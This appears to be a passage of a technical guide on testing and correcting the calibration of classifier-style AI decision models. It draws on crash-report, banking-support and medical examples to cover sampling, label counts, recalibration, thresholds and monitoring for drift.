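The effect is largest for pregnancy. Jev gave 0.12% of accounts a probability above 0.5 of mentioning that someone was pregnant, and its selections matched the coders' labels perfectly (though only four labels were positive). But its average probability was 1.18%, about ten times as high. Four fifths of that average came from accounts given the minimum probability of 0.01. A user can get lower probabilities by recalibrating, because the corrected values don't have to be multiples of 0.01. On the fitted curve, an output of 0.01 becomes about 0.0002.

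Rounding makes Jev's calibration easier to test because it limits the yes/no values to at most 100 different ones. Rafe and Das could therefore compare each value with its observed frequency without choosing bins.

### The same answers against other labels and other models

Rafe and Das also compared Jev's answers with the crash forms. Officers often describe something in their account but don't record it on the form, so many correct answers looked wrong. For drug use, agreement corrected for chance was 0.48 between Jev and the form, and 0.96 between Jev and the coders.

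The average calibration error hardly depended on the reference, probably because most answers are clear negatives whichever labels a tester uses. The slope did. For vehicles that lost traction on a wet road, it was 0.97 against the form and 2.35 against the coders' labels. A tester with only the forms would have seen no sign that these probabilities were not extreme enough. (The form has no exact field for this event, so part of the difference may come from the substitute that Rafe and Das used.)

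They then gave the same accounts and criteria to two large language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each to state a probability. F1 in this table combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds:

| Model | F1 | Calibration error | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 | 0.0045 |
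| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 | 0.0056 |

The most accurate model was the worst calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated but had the worst Brier score, because it missed more of the true cases. The two language models could reason before answering and processed 20 accounts at a time, so the comparison with Jev is uneven.

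These results show why larger models are a doubtful reference for calibration: without human labels, nobody could have known which one to copy. On this task, a small model trained to match Fable 5.1 would overstate how common the events are, while one trained to match GPT-5.6 Sol would be close to calibrated.

Rafe and Das studied one state, one version of Jev and one set of questions, so they call it a hypothesis that their results transfer to other settings. They expect their correction to fail wherever the events are more or less common than in Texas. The questions could also fail in places where officers use different phrases.

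### Banking questions

Islam's test is closer to a support inbox. Jev had to assign each of 1,232 messages from BANKING77 to one of 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.086, which equals the difference between these figures. The ECE would have been larger than the difference if Jev had been overconfident in some confidence bins and underconfident in others, so it must have been overconfident, or nearly calibrated, in every bin.

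The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Islam concludes that Jev's confidence was reliable at the top of the scale, which is fair for many purposes. But if 1.0 means at least 0.995 before rounding, a calibrated model would have made at most two or three mistakes in these roughly 505 answers, whereas Jev made about 13.

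Jev's separate "confidence" field can be far from the probability of the selected option. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) reproduces a response in which the top option has a probability of 0.51 and the confidence field is 0.27. Islam's figures probably refer to the top option's probability, because temperature scaling works on the option probabilities. If they refer to the confidence field, which is usually lower, the option probabilities were even more overconfident than Islam's figures indicate.

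A temperature fitted on 50 labels lowered the median error on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels the median error was 0.058, so the extra labels barely helped. One reason may be that temperature scaling can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which would leave the two fifths of answers that Jev returns as exactly 1 uncorrected.

### What a zero does to the log score

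Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of the messages (about 76), which accounted for 30% of its mistakes. If the bank's software showed employees only the categories with a probability above 0, the correct one would be missing from the list for these messages.

Even one of these zeros makes the average log score infinite, so the tester has to replace them with a small number. These are the amounts that the 6.2% of messages would then add to the average:

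| Number that replaces 0 | Added to the average log score |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.43 |
| 0.000001 | 0.86 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.14 |

For comparison, a program that gave each of the 77 categories an equal probability would score 4.34. Two testers with identical data could report scores that differ by 1.8 only because they replaced the zeros differently. The Brier score doesn't have this problem because it can't exceed 2 for any message, even when summed over all the options, so these messages add at most 0.124 to the average.

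The zeros are probably small probabilities that Jev rounded down. With 77 options, a category could easily have a probability of 0.004, and once that is rounded to zero, a user can't distinguish it from one in a billion.

### How far can the banking result be trusted?

Islam works for Verne, which sells engineering services, so a post about a model that needs careful checking is useful advertising for the firm. That is no reason to doubt the numbers. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the test for about ten cents.

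The public data are a bigger limitation. BANKING77 has been available since 2020, so Jev may have seen its messages and labels in training, which would make its results better than they would be on a bank's new mail. But some of the categories overlap, so some of the answers scored as wrong may be reasonable. If 5% of the messages had a wrong label and Jev answered all of them correctly, its true accuracy would be 84.5%, and more than half of the measured overconfidence would disappear.

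The mix of messages is probably also artificial. Islam may have used 16 messages from each of the 77 categories, since that would total exactly 1,232. A real bank gets far more questions about some topics than others, and a different mix could raise or lower the calibration error.

### Yes/no questions and lists of options

Jev's yes/no probabilities didn't go below 0.01 on the crash accounts, which is too high for rare events. Its probabilities for choices among options and ratings on a scale can reach 0, which is too low for anything that might happen. In Parikh's example, Jev rated the enthusiasm of a restaurant review and gave the lowest level a probability of 0. OpenAI's yes/no probabilities can also go below 0.01, since Willison's question about mammals got an answer of 0.0.

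TypeSafe AI explains that Jev answers each question in isolation, so its answers to separate yes/no questions may be inconsistent. If the floor of 0.01 applies generally, a bank that asked 77 yes/no questions about one message would get probabilities adding up to at least 0.77, even if none of the categories applied.

A firm can often ask Jev the same question in either form, as a yes/no question ("Is this message technical?") or as a choice between "technical" and "not technical". Suppose that, for one group of messages, Jev always gives "technical" a probability of 0.70 in the yes/no form and 0.85 in the choice form. The true share of technical messages in the group can't match both, so at least one form gives the wrong probability. In Porcedda's test on known chances, the average error was three times as large for True/False choices as for yes/no questions. A correction fitted on one form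 therefore shouldn't be applied to the other without a new check.

### Six models on the same logs

Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, compared products from five companies on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles enquiries about renting apartments. People had already labelled each log as a pass or a failure. A log could fail, for example, because the agent hadn't managed to book a viewing or hadn't passed the customer on to a human. The models were Jev 1.13, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions API. Each returned a probability that the log contained a failure.

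OpenAI's model separated the failures from the passes best. Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% precision and 80% recall. OpenAI, Perplexity and d1-ultra could reach both at some threshold, but Jev, d1 and Clef Flash could not. Recalibrating those three wouldn't have helped, because a correction that keeps the logs in the same order can't separate the failures from the passes any better. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only 100 logs. If 40 of them contained failures, a recall of 80% would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

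By default, users of these models flag a log when its probability is at least 0.5. Husain and Saha found that other thresholds gave a better F1, especially for d1 and Clef Flash. They give the example of a model that returns 0.40 for every failure and 0.10 for every pass, which separates the logs perfectly but finds no failures at the default threshold.

That invented model is clearly miscalibrated, but scoring better at a different threshold doesn't always indicate miscalibration. F1 is twice the number of failures found, divided by the number of flagged logs plus the number of actual failures. Flagging one more log with a true probability p of failure adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it improves F1 when p is above F1/2. Even a perfectly calibrated model with a best F1 of 0.80 has a best threshold of about 0.40, so the gain from moving a threshold can't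 be used to measure calibration.

Accuracy also varies with the task. Islam quotes a study by Ibrahim and Zaki in which a decision model did worse than the best language model on 14 of 15 text-labelling tasks. Its median shortfall was 11.6 points in F1 averaged over the categories, but its median cost was 44 times lower. A buyer can't judge from a low F1 how far to trust the probabilities. On the crash accounts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate than Jev but much better calibrated.

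### Do the errors point in the same direction?

When Jev was moderately sure that a description applied, it was overconfident on both the crash accounts and the banking messages. On the curve for the crash accounts, a "yes" with a probability of 0.65 is right about 55% of the time. In the banking test, answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Islam describes Jev as underconfident on the crash accounts and overconfident on the banking messages, but the two results are more alike than that suggests.

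The overall results differ mainly because nearly all the correct answers about crashes are "no", while a choice among 77 categories has no such default answer. When Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.35, and so "no" 0.65, "no" was correct 86% of the time according to the curve. A model that slightly overstates the probability of every rare event is underconfident in most of its answers, because it usually answers "no".

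The other evidence on Jev is fairly consistent with this. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, which had Jev choose among options, its confidence exceeded its accuracy on nearly all the datasets, and Porcedda found that it gave "True" too much probability. Jev may tend to accept whatever description it judges, but these errors may also have unrelated causes. A model that didn't know how rare the events are would make the same error on the crash accounts, and overlapping categories could explain part of the error in the banking test.

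Two clear failures show that not all of Jev's answers are calibrated, but they are too few to predict how large the error will be on another firm's messages, or even to be sure of its direction. They are also no evidence about the calibration of the other companies' models, because the three models in the crash study differed so much on identical questions.

Both tests used version 1.13 of Jev, which TypeSafe can replace at any time. Rafe and Das warn that audits of commercial models go out of date for this reason. They recorded the version identifier returned with every response, which lets users notice a change of model but not prevent it.

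## How can calibration be checked on the task itself?

Suppose the firm that received the Stripe message gets 10,000 support messages a month and wants a decision model to send each one to the technical, billing or sales team. To learn whether it can rely on the model's confidence, the firm has to compare that confidence with correct answers for its own messages. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each message can label 400 of them with the correct team in an afternoon.

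The firm first fixes the model version, the wording of the question and the number it will read. With Jev, that number should be the probability of the selected option, not the separate "confidence" field. The firm then runs the model for a month and records its probabilities. Employees keep routing messages as before and don't see the probabilities.

### Draw the messages at random

The 400 messages should be a random sample of everything that arrived, including spam and messages that fit none of the teams. Using only messages that somebody has already looked at can bias the sample. For example, teams are much more likely to send back misrouted messages than correctly routed ones, so a sample of returned messages would contain too many errors.

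Suppose the model routes 100 messages with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. The teams send back 12 of the 20 misrouted messages and, by mistake, 4 of the others. If the firm labels only the 16 returned messages, it finds that the model was right on 4 of them, or 25%. The point on the reliability diagram then falls far below the diagonal, and the model looks very overconfident even though it is calibrated. If the firm also counts every unreturned message as correct, it finds 12 errors and an accuracy of 88%, so the model looks underconfident.

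Labelling only the cases that a model flags shows whether its probabilities are calibrated for those cases but not for the rest. If a bank checks every message with a fraud probability above 0.5, the right half of its diagram is correct, because the bank chose the messages by the same probability that the diagram plots. The left half is empty, so the bank can't tell how much fraud the model missed.

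The right half also becomes unreliable if people choose which flagged cases to check using information the model doesn't have. This happens with thyroid nodules, because usually only the nodules that surgeons remove get a definite diagnosis. Surgeons tend to leave harmless-looking nodules alone, so cancer is more common among the labelled cases than among all patients. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* names this selection as the most frequent source of bias in the studies it reviewed.

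### Write the rules, then label

Before anyone labels a message, the firm writes down what belongs to each team, including awkward cases such as failed payment integrations. The model and the employees should work from the same text, as Jev and the coders did in the test on police crash reports. Rafe and Das also kept each coder from seeing Jev's answers, the crash form and the other coders' labels.

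Hiding the model's answer matters because an employee who sees "technical: 0.84" on the screen may well agree without much thought. The effect can be less direct in a hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They counted a patient as a case only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture. A warning can prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a case that the software predicted correctly. The effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched to the new software.

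Several people should label some of the messages independently. Suppose two employees each mislabel 5% of messages at random on the question "technical or not?". They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of messages. A model that is right 95% of the time will also appear to be right on only 90.5% when scored against one employee's labels. So if the employees agree on about 90% of messages, a gap of 4 or 5 points at the top of the diagram could come entirely from labeling errors. When they disagree because a message is ambiguous, the firm has to decide whether to use a single ruling or the share of votes for each label.

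Leaving out disputed cases can make a model look better than it is. Rafe and Das dropped 49 such cases and report an F1 of 0.908 on the rest. Counting all 49 as errors lowers it to 0.875, and counting them all as correct raises it to 0.912. A firm can report the same lower and upper limits for its own model.

If the labels show that a rule is badly worded, the firm can rewrite it, but it then needs to test the new wording on new messages. Rafe and Das did not reword their four weakest questions because they could have kept changing the wording until the questions passed on the same labels.

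### How many labels?

The margin of error for an observed frequency p, at 95% confidence, is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 messages whose confidence is near 0.8, the 95% margin of error is 7.8 percentage points, and with 400 it is 3.9. These counts include only messages near that confidence, so if a quarter of all messages are, the firm has to label 400 messages to get 100 of them and 1,600 to get 400.

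Medical researchers routinely test prediction models on new patients, and they have rules of thumb for how much data the whole diagram needs. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They recommended at least 100 patients who had the predicted event, ideally 200 or more. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. In a diagram of confidence, the two groups are right and wrong answers. If a model is right on 77% of messages, getting 200 wrong answers takes about 870 messages.

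Smaller tests can badly mislead. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model for covid-19 patients. At a predicted risk of 0.9, the fitted curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1. They consider fixed rules of thumb for sample size only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are spread. They provide software that calculates the sample size needed for a particular model and setting.

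Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, which help a firm decide what its sample can show:

| Level | What has to match | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average probability and the overall rate | A modest random sample |
| Weak | Also the spread of the probabilities (slope 1, intercept 0) | About 100 cases of each outcome |
| Moderate | The frequency at every stated probability | 200 or more of each outcome |
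| Strong | The frequency for every combination of features | Not achievable in practice |

The moderate level is the ordinary definition of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues accept testing only the slope and intercept when few labels are available.

### Rare categories

If 1.6% of messages report fraud, a random sample of 400 contains about six of them. The firm can do better by dividing the messages into bands by the model's fraud probability and labelling a larger share of the high bands. Each labelled message then gets a weight equal to the number of messages it represents:

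| Fraud probability | Messages | Labelled | Fraud found | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 9,500 | 200 | 1 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Above 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 1 | 70 |

The estimated total is 157.5 fraud reports. A threshold of 0.5 catches 70 of them, so its recall is 44%. Without the weights, the firm would count 70 of 81 and report 86% recall. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with medical records, where weighting lowers recall from 94% to 62%. Precision didn't need correcting, because it depends only on the flagged records.

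The weights also magnify the effect of chance. Finding one fraud report among 200 messages from the lowest band is compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 2.8%, or anything from 1 to 260 missed reports in that band. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Labeling more messages in the lowest band would narrow this range most. Rafe and Das used five bands, and their largest weight was 189 times the smallest, so their 2,416 labels were only as informative as about 1,265 equally weighted ones.

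The firm can calculate the observed frequency within a narrow band without weights, but it needs weights for any average over all messages, such as the expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score.

### Read three results together

Suppose the random sample of 400 messages gives these results:

| Confidence | Messages | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.95 | 200 | 186 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.96 |
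| Near 0.80 | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.76 |
| Near 0.60 | 100 | 53 | 0.53 | 0.43–0.62 |

On the reliability diagram, only the middle point is clearly off the diagonal. The overall count is stronger evidence of miscalibration. The confidences add up to 330 expected right answers, but the model got 307, which is 3.3 standard deviations too few.

The ECE is 0.058, whereas a calibrated model would have one of about 0.024 by chance. The calibration slope is 0.97 and the intercept is −0.38, so the confidences have about the right spread but are too high.

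The model's Brier score is 0.154. A forecaster that always stated the overall rate of 0.77 would score 0.178, so the model does 14% better. Its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones and is therefore worth correcting.

Other combinations call for different responses:

| Diagram, ECE and slope | Brier score against the base rate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with narrow intervals | Clearly better | Use the probabilities as they are |
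| Good, with narrow intervals | No better | Don't use them to pick out cases, because they hardly differ between right and wrong answers |
| Poor | Clearly better | Recalibrate |
| Poor | Worse | Recalibrate and score again, since large calibration errors can hide a useful ranking |
| High ECE, but every point within a wide interval | Either | Label more messages |
| Low ECE, but a slope far from 1 | Either | Look at the middle of the range, where there may be few cases |

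The last row describes Jev on the crash accounts, where the ECE was only 0.023 but the slope was 1.63.

Comparing a model's score with the score from always stating the base rate can also expose a mistake in the analysis. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports a Brier score of 0.21 after recalibration, for patients of whom 23% were malnourished. Always stating 23% would score 0.18, which is better. But the recalibrated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, and such probabilities can't score worse than always stating the base rate. The score is labelled "rescaled" in one of the paper's tables, so it is probably not an ordinary Brier score.

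### Repeat the test for groups, sources and periods

A model that is overconfident on chats and underconfident on e-mails can look perfectly calibrated overall, because the errors cancel. Liou and colleagues found that calibration differed between groups in a model that estimated patients' risk of malnutrition at five New York hospitals. The model overestimated the risk for both sexes, but more for women (calibration intercept −1.49) than for men (−0.88). Its calibration also differed between Black and White patients, which a test of ranking alone would have missed because the model ranked patients in both groups about equally well.

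The firm might compare calibration across languages, between e-mail and chat, between new and old customers, and between the first and second halves of the month. It should choose the groups in advance. If it checks ten groups of a perfectly calibrated model, there is a 40% chance that at least one falls outside its 95% interval. A surprising result in one group is a reason to label more of that group's messages before correcting anything.

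### Recalibrate on one part and test on another

A correction always looks good on the labels used to fit it, so the firm needs other labels to test it. It can split its sample in half or, better, fit the correction on one month and test it on the next. Liou and colleagues fitted a correction on nearly 50,000 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022 and tested it on 17,278 from 2023. Before correction, the intercept was −1.17 and the slope was 1.37. On the later patients, the corrected probabilities had an intercept of −0.07 and a slope of 0.88.

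Related messages should stay on the same side of the split. If a customer writes five times about one problem, putting three of the messages in one half and two in the other makes the test too easy. Because a single crash account supplied up to 16 labels, Rafe and Das split their data by account.

In the 400 messages, the slope was already close to 1, which suggests that the firm should lower all the confidences by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The best shift, −0.42, turns 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.93, 0.72 and 0.50. The best temperature, 1.27, turns them into 0.91, 0.75 and 0.58. The observed shares were 0.93, 0.68 and 0.53, so the shift fits better, even though each correction has only one parameter. The shift corrects only the confidence in the selected team, not the probabilities of the other two.

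A few dozen labels are enough to fit one parameter if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The standard error of the shift is 0.13 with 400 labels, but it would be about 0.37 with 50, nearly as large as the shift. For a model with a moderate error like this one, a correction fitted on 50 labels could easily make the probabilities worse. In Afrin and Shihab's study, the language models that graded other models' answers were much further off, and a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new task usually helped. Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, made the Brier score worse in 12% of cases on the same labels, compared with 9% for the temperature.

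More flexible corrections need more data because they also fit noise in the sample. On the crash accounts, Platt scaling and isotonic regression reduced the ECE equally. But on held-out labels the slope was 0.97 after Platt scaling and 0.77 after isotonic regression, so isotonic regression, the more flexible method, had made the probabilities too extreme. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about retraining a whole classifier on a few new labels. If some labels are wrong at random, the new classifier may learn chance patterns in the mistakes, whereas estimating a single error rate averages them out.

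Roschewitz and colleagues compared newer methods designed for changing data with simple corrections on realistic changes in images, and found that the newer methods often brought no significant improvement.

### Set the threshold from costs

The firm can now decide which messages to forward automatically. Suppose a misrouted message costs it $10 in delay and extra work, and having an employee route a message correctly costs $2.50. If the model's answer is right with probability p, forwarding the message automatically costs $10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the employee's $2.50 when p is above 0.75.

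If the firm relied on the model's confidence, it would forward the messages scored near 0.80. But only 68% of those answers are right, so forwarding them costs $3.20 each instead of $2.50. A quarter of the 10,000 monthly messages fall into this group, so the mistake would cost about $1,750 a month. The interval for this group's accuracy just reaches 0.76, so it would be worth labeling a few more messages before deciding.

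The problem could not have been seen from the precision over all the forwarded messages, because the model is right on 254 of the 300 messages near 0.80 or 0.95 (85%), which is above 75%. The threshold should depend on the model's accuracy on messages close to it, and the very confident answers give no information about that.

Poor calibration can change many decisions even when a model ranks cases well. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models of heart disease risk on two million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. With a treatment threshold of 20% risk, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other selected 206.

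After recalibration, the firm has to reset its thresholds. The correction by Liou and colleagues lowered most of the predicted malnutrition risks, and the share of malnourished patients the model detected fell from 75% to 35%. The correction didn't change the ranking of patients, so a lower threshold would have recovered the missed cases, but it would also have brought back the false alarms that the correction had removed.

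A threshold from another organisation is a poor substitute for one's own. Wong and colleagues found the score at which the sepsis software detected 60% of cases at each of four health systems. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 14 at one system and 29, 35 and 37 at the others, although all four had adjusted the software to their own data. If the first system had used a threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than expected.

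Thresholds can overfit as well. Husain and Saha recommend dividing the labelled cases into five parts, choosing the threshold on four and measuring precision and recall on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test. They also advise against relaxing a minimum requirement when no threshold meets it. Rafe and Das found that a new threshold seemed to raise F1 from 0.45 to 0.87 on the question of whether someone wasn't wearing a seat belt, but there were only five positive labels, and they judged the threshold unstable.

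For rare events, an overall error rate is a useless target, because a program that never flags anything can meet it. Rafe and Das instead calculated what share of the flagged accounts a person would have to read for 90% of the accepted flags to be right. The share was 0.8% for all 16 questions combined, but for individual questions it ranged from zero (for six of them) to 72% (for driving the wrong way). A firm with several categories should likewise set a separate threshold for each.

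### When a model moves to a new place

In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from a different place or time than the ones it was built on. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether a patient with chest pain has a blocked coronary artery. Researchers built it with data from 5,677 patients at 18 centres in Europe and the United States, of whom 31% had the disease. Others then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, of whom 44% had it. The calibration intercept was −1.04, which means the probabilities were too high overall, and the calibration slope was 0.63, which means they were too extreme. Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck data improved its calibration.

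The model overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there and one would expect an underestimate. The formula for new base rates would have multiplied the odds by 1.75 and made the error larger. Something other than the base rate must have differed between the two groups, and only the diagnoses of the Innsbruck patients could reveal it.

*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports an error in the opposite direction. The model predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after an operation on the aorta. It was almost perfectly calibrated on patients from the original hospital, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. At a second hospital the intercept was 1.633 and the slope 0.859, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 84% on the fitted curve. Different discharge policies at the two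 hospitals are one likely reason.

### Checking without new labels

Labels cost money, so a firm may want to learn what it can from new messages without labeling them. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average estimates the accuracy. In the sample of 400, the average would have given an estimate of 82.5%, but the actual accuracy was 77%.

Two better methods start from an old labelled sample. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) uses the change in average confidence. If average confidence falls from 82.5% to 79% next month, a simple version of the method lowers the estimated accuracy by the same 3.5 points, from 77% to about 73%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets a threshold that 77% of the old confidences exceed, to match the old accuracy. If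 only 71% of the new confidences exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 71%.

Both methods assume that confidence falls when accuracy does, and by a similar amount. Neither can detect a change in the labelling rules, such as a decision to send failed integrations to billing. They would also have failed on the classifiers that stayed confident when clouds covered their satellite images. Dogah cites a finding by Guillory and colleagues that estimates based on confidence get worse when data change naturally.

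Newer methods refine the idea. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) combines several confidence scores and corrects the confidence separately for each class, so that common classes don't dominate the correction. Its estimates of several measures, including accuracy and F1, were better than those of earlier methods. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also uses the spread of predictions across classes. A model that suddenly sends nearly everything to billing has probably got worse, even if its confidence is high.

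Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that no method that uses only unlabelled messages can work for every possible change. Suppose all the new messages look identical, and either 25% or 75% of them are technical. The unlabelled messages are the same in both cases, so any such method returns the same probability, which must be off by at least 25 points in one of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about performance on each class, and finds that a labelled sample is enough to determine it.

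Corrections that need no new labels depend on equally strong assumptions. Estimating the new base rates from the model's outputs and adjusting for them works only if the messages within each class look the same as before. When Afrin and Shihab changed only the base rates in a simulation, this correction lowered the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true base rates would have lowered it to 0.173. When they moved between real tasks, the correction raised the score by 0.023 on average and made it worse about half the time.

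When the mix of inputs changes, another approach is to refit the correction on the old labels, giving more weight to the kinds of message that have become more common. This also worked in a simulation designed for it, lowering the score from 0.324 to 0.256. It did not help when the correction was carried from one real task to another, because hardly any of the old texts resembled the new ones.

These methods are still useful as warnings. A sharp fall in average confidence, or a jump in the share of messages assigned to one team, is a good reason to label a new sample early, but something may have changed even if the average stays steady.

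### When to repeat the test

Even a large, successful test can go out of date. The covid-19 model in Riley and colleagues' simulation was built on data from 66,705 patients and tested on another 8,239, where its calibration slope was 0.96. They still call for a new test because vaccines have since changed which patients become seriously ill.

Some events call for a new test at once:

- a new version of the model (which the firm can spot if it stores the version identifiers), or a new wording of the question
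- a change in the rules for labelling
- a new product, language or source of messages
- a switch between yes/no questions and a list of options

To detect slower changes, the firm can label 100 random messages every month and compare the number of right answers with the sum of the corrected confidences. With the same mix as before, it should expect about 77 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a result below 69 would be a clear warning. This check would catch a drop of 8 points in about half of the months, but it would usually miss a drop of 3 or 4. The firm should also add up the results over several months, because the margin of error with 400 labels is half that with 100.

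Once the model is routing messages, employees see its choices, so their own labels are no longer independent of it. The firm can avoid this by having an employee route the 100 messages without seeing the model's answers. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis software silently side by side, but the hospitals needed the alerts. A firm that routes support messages can easily do without the model's answers for 100 of them a month.
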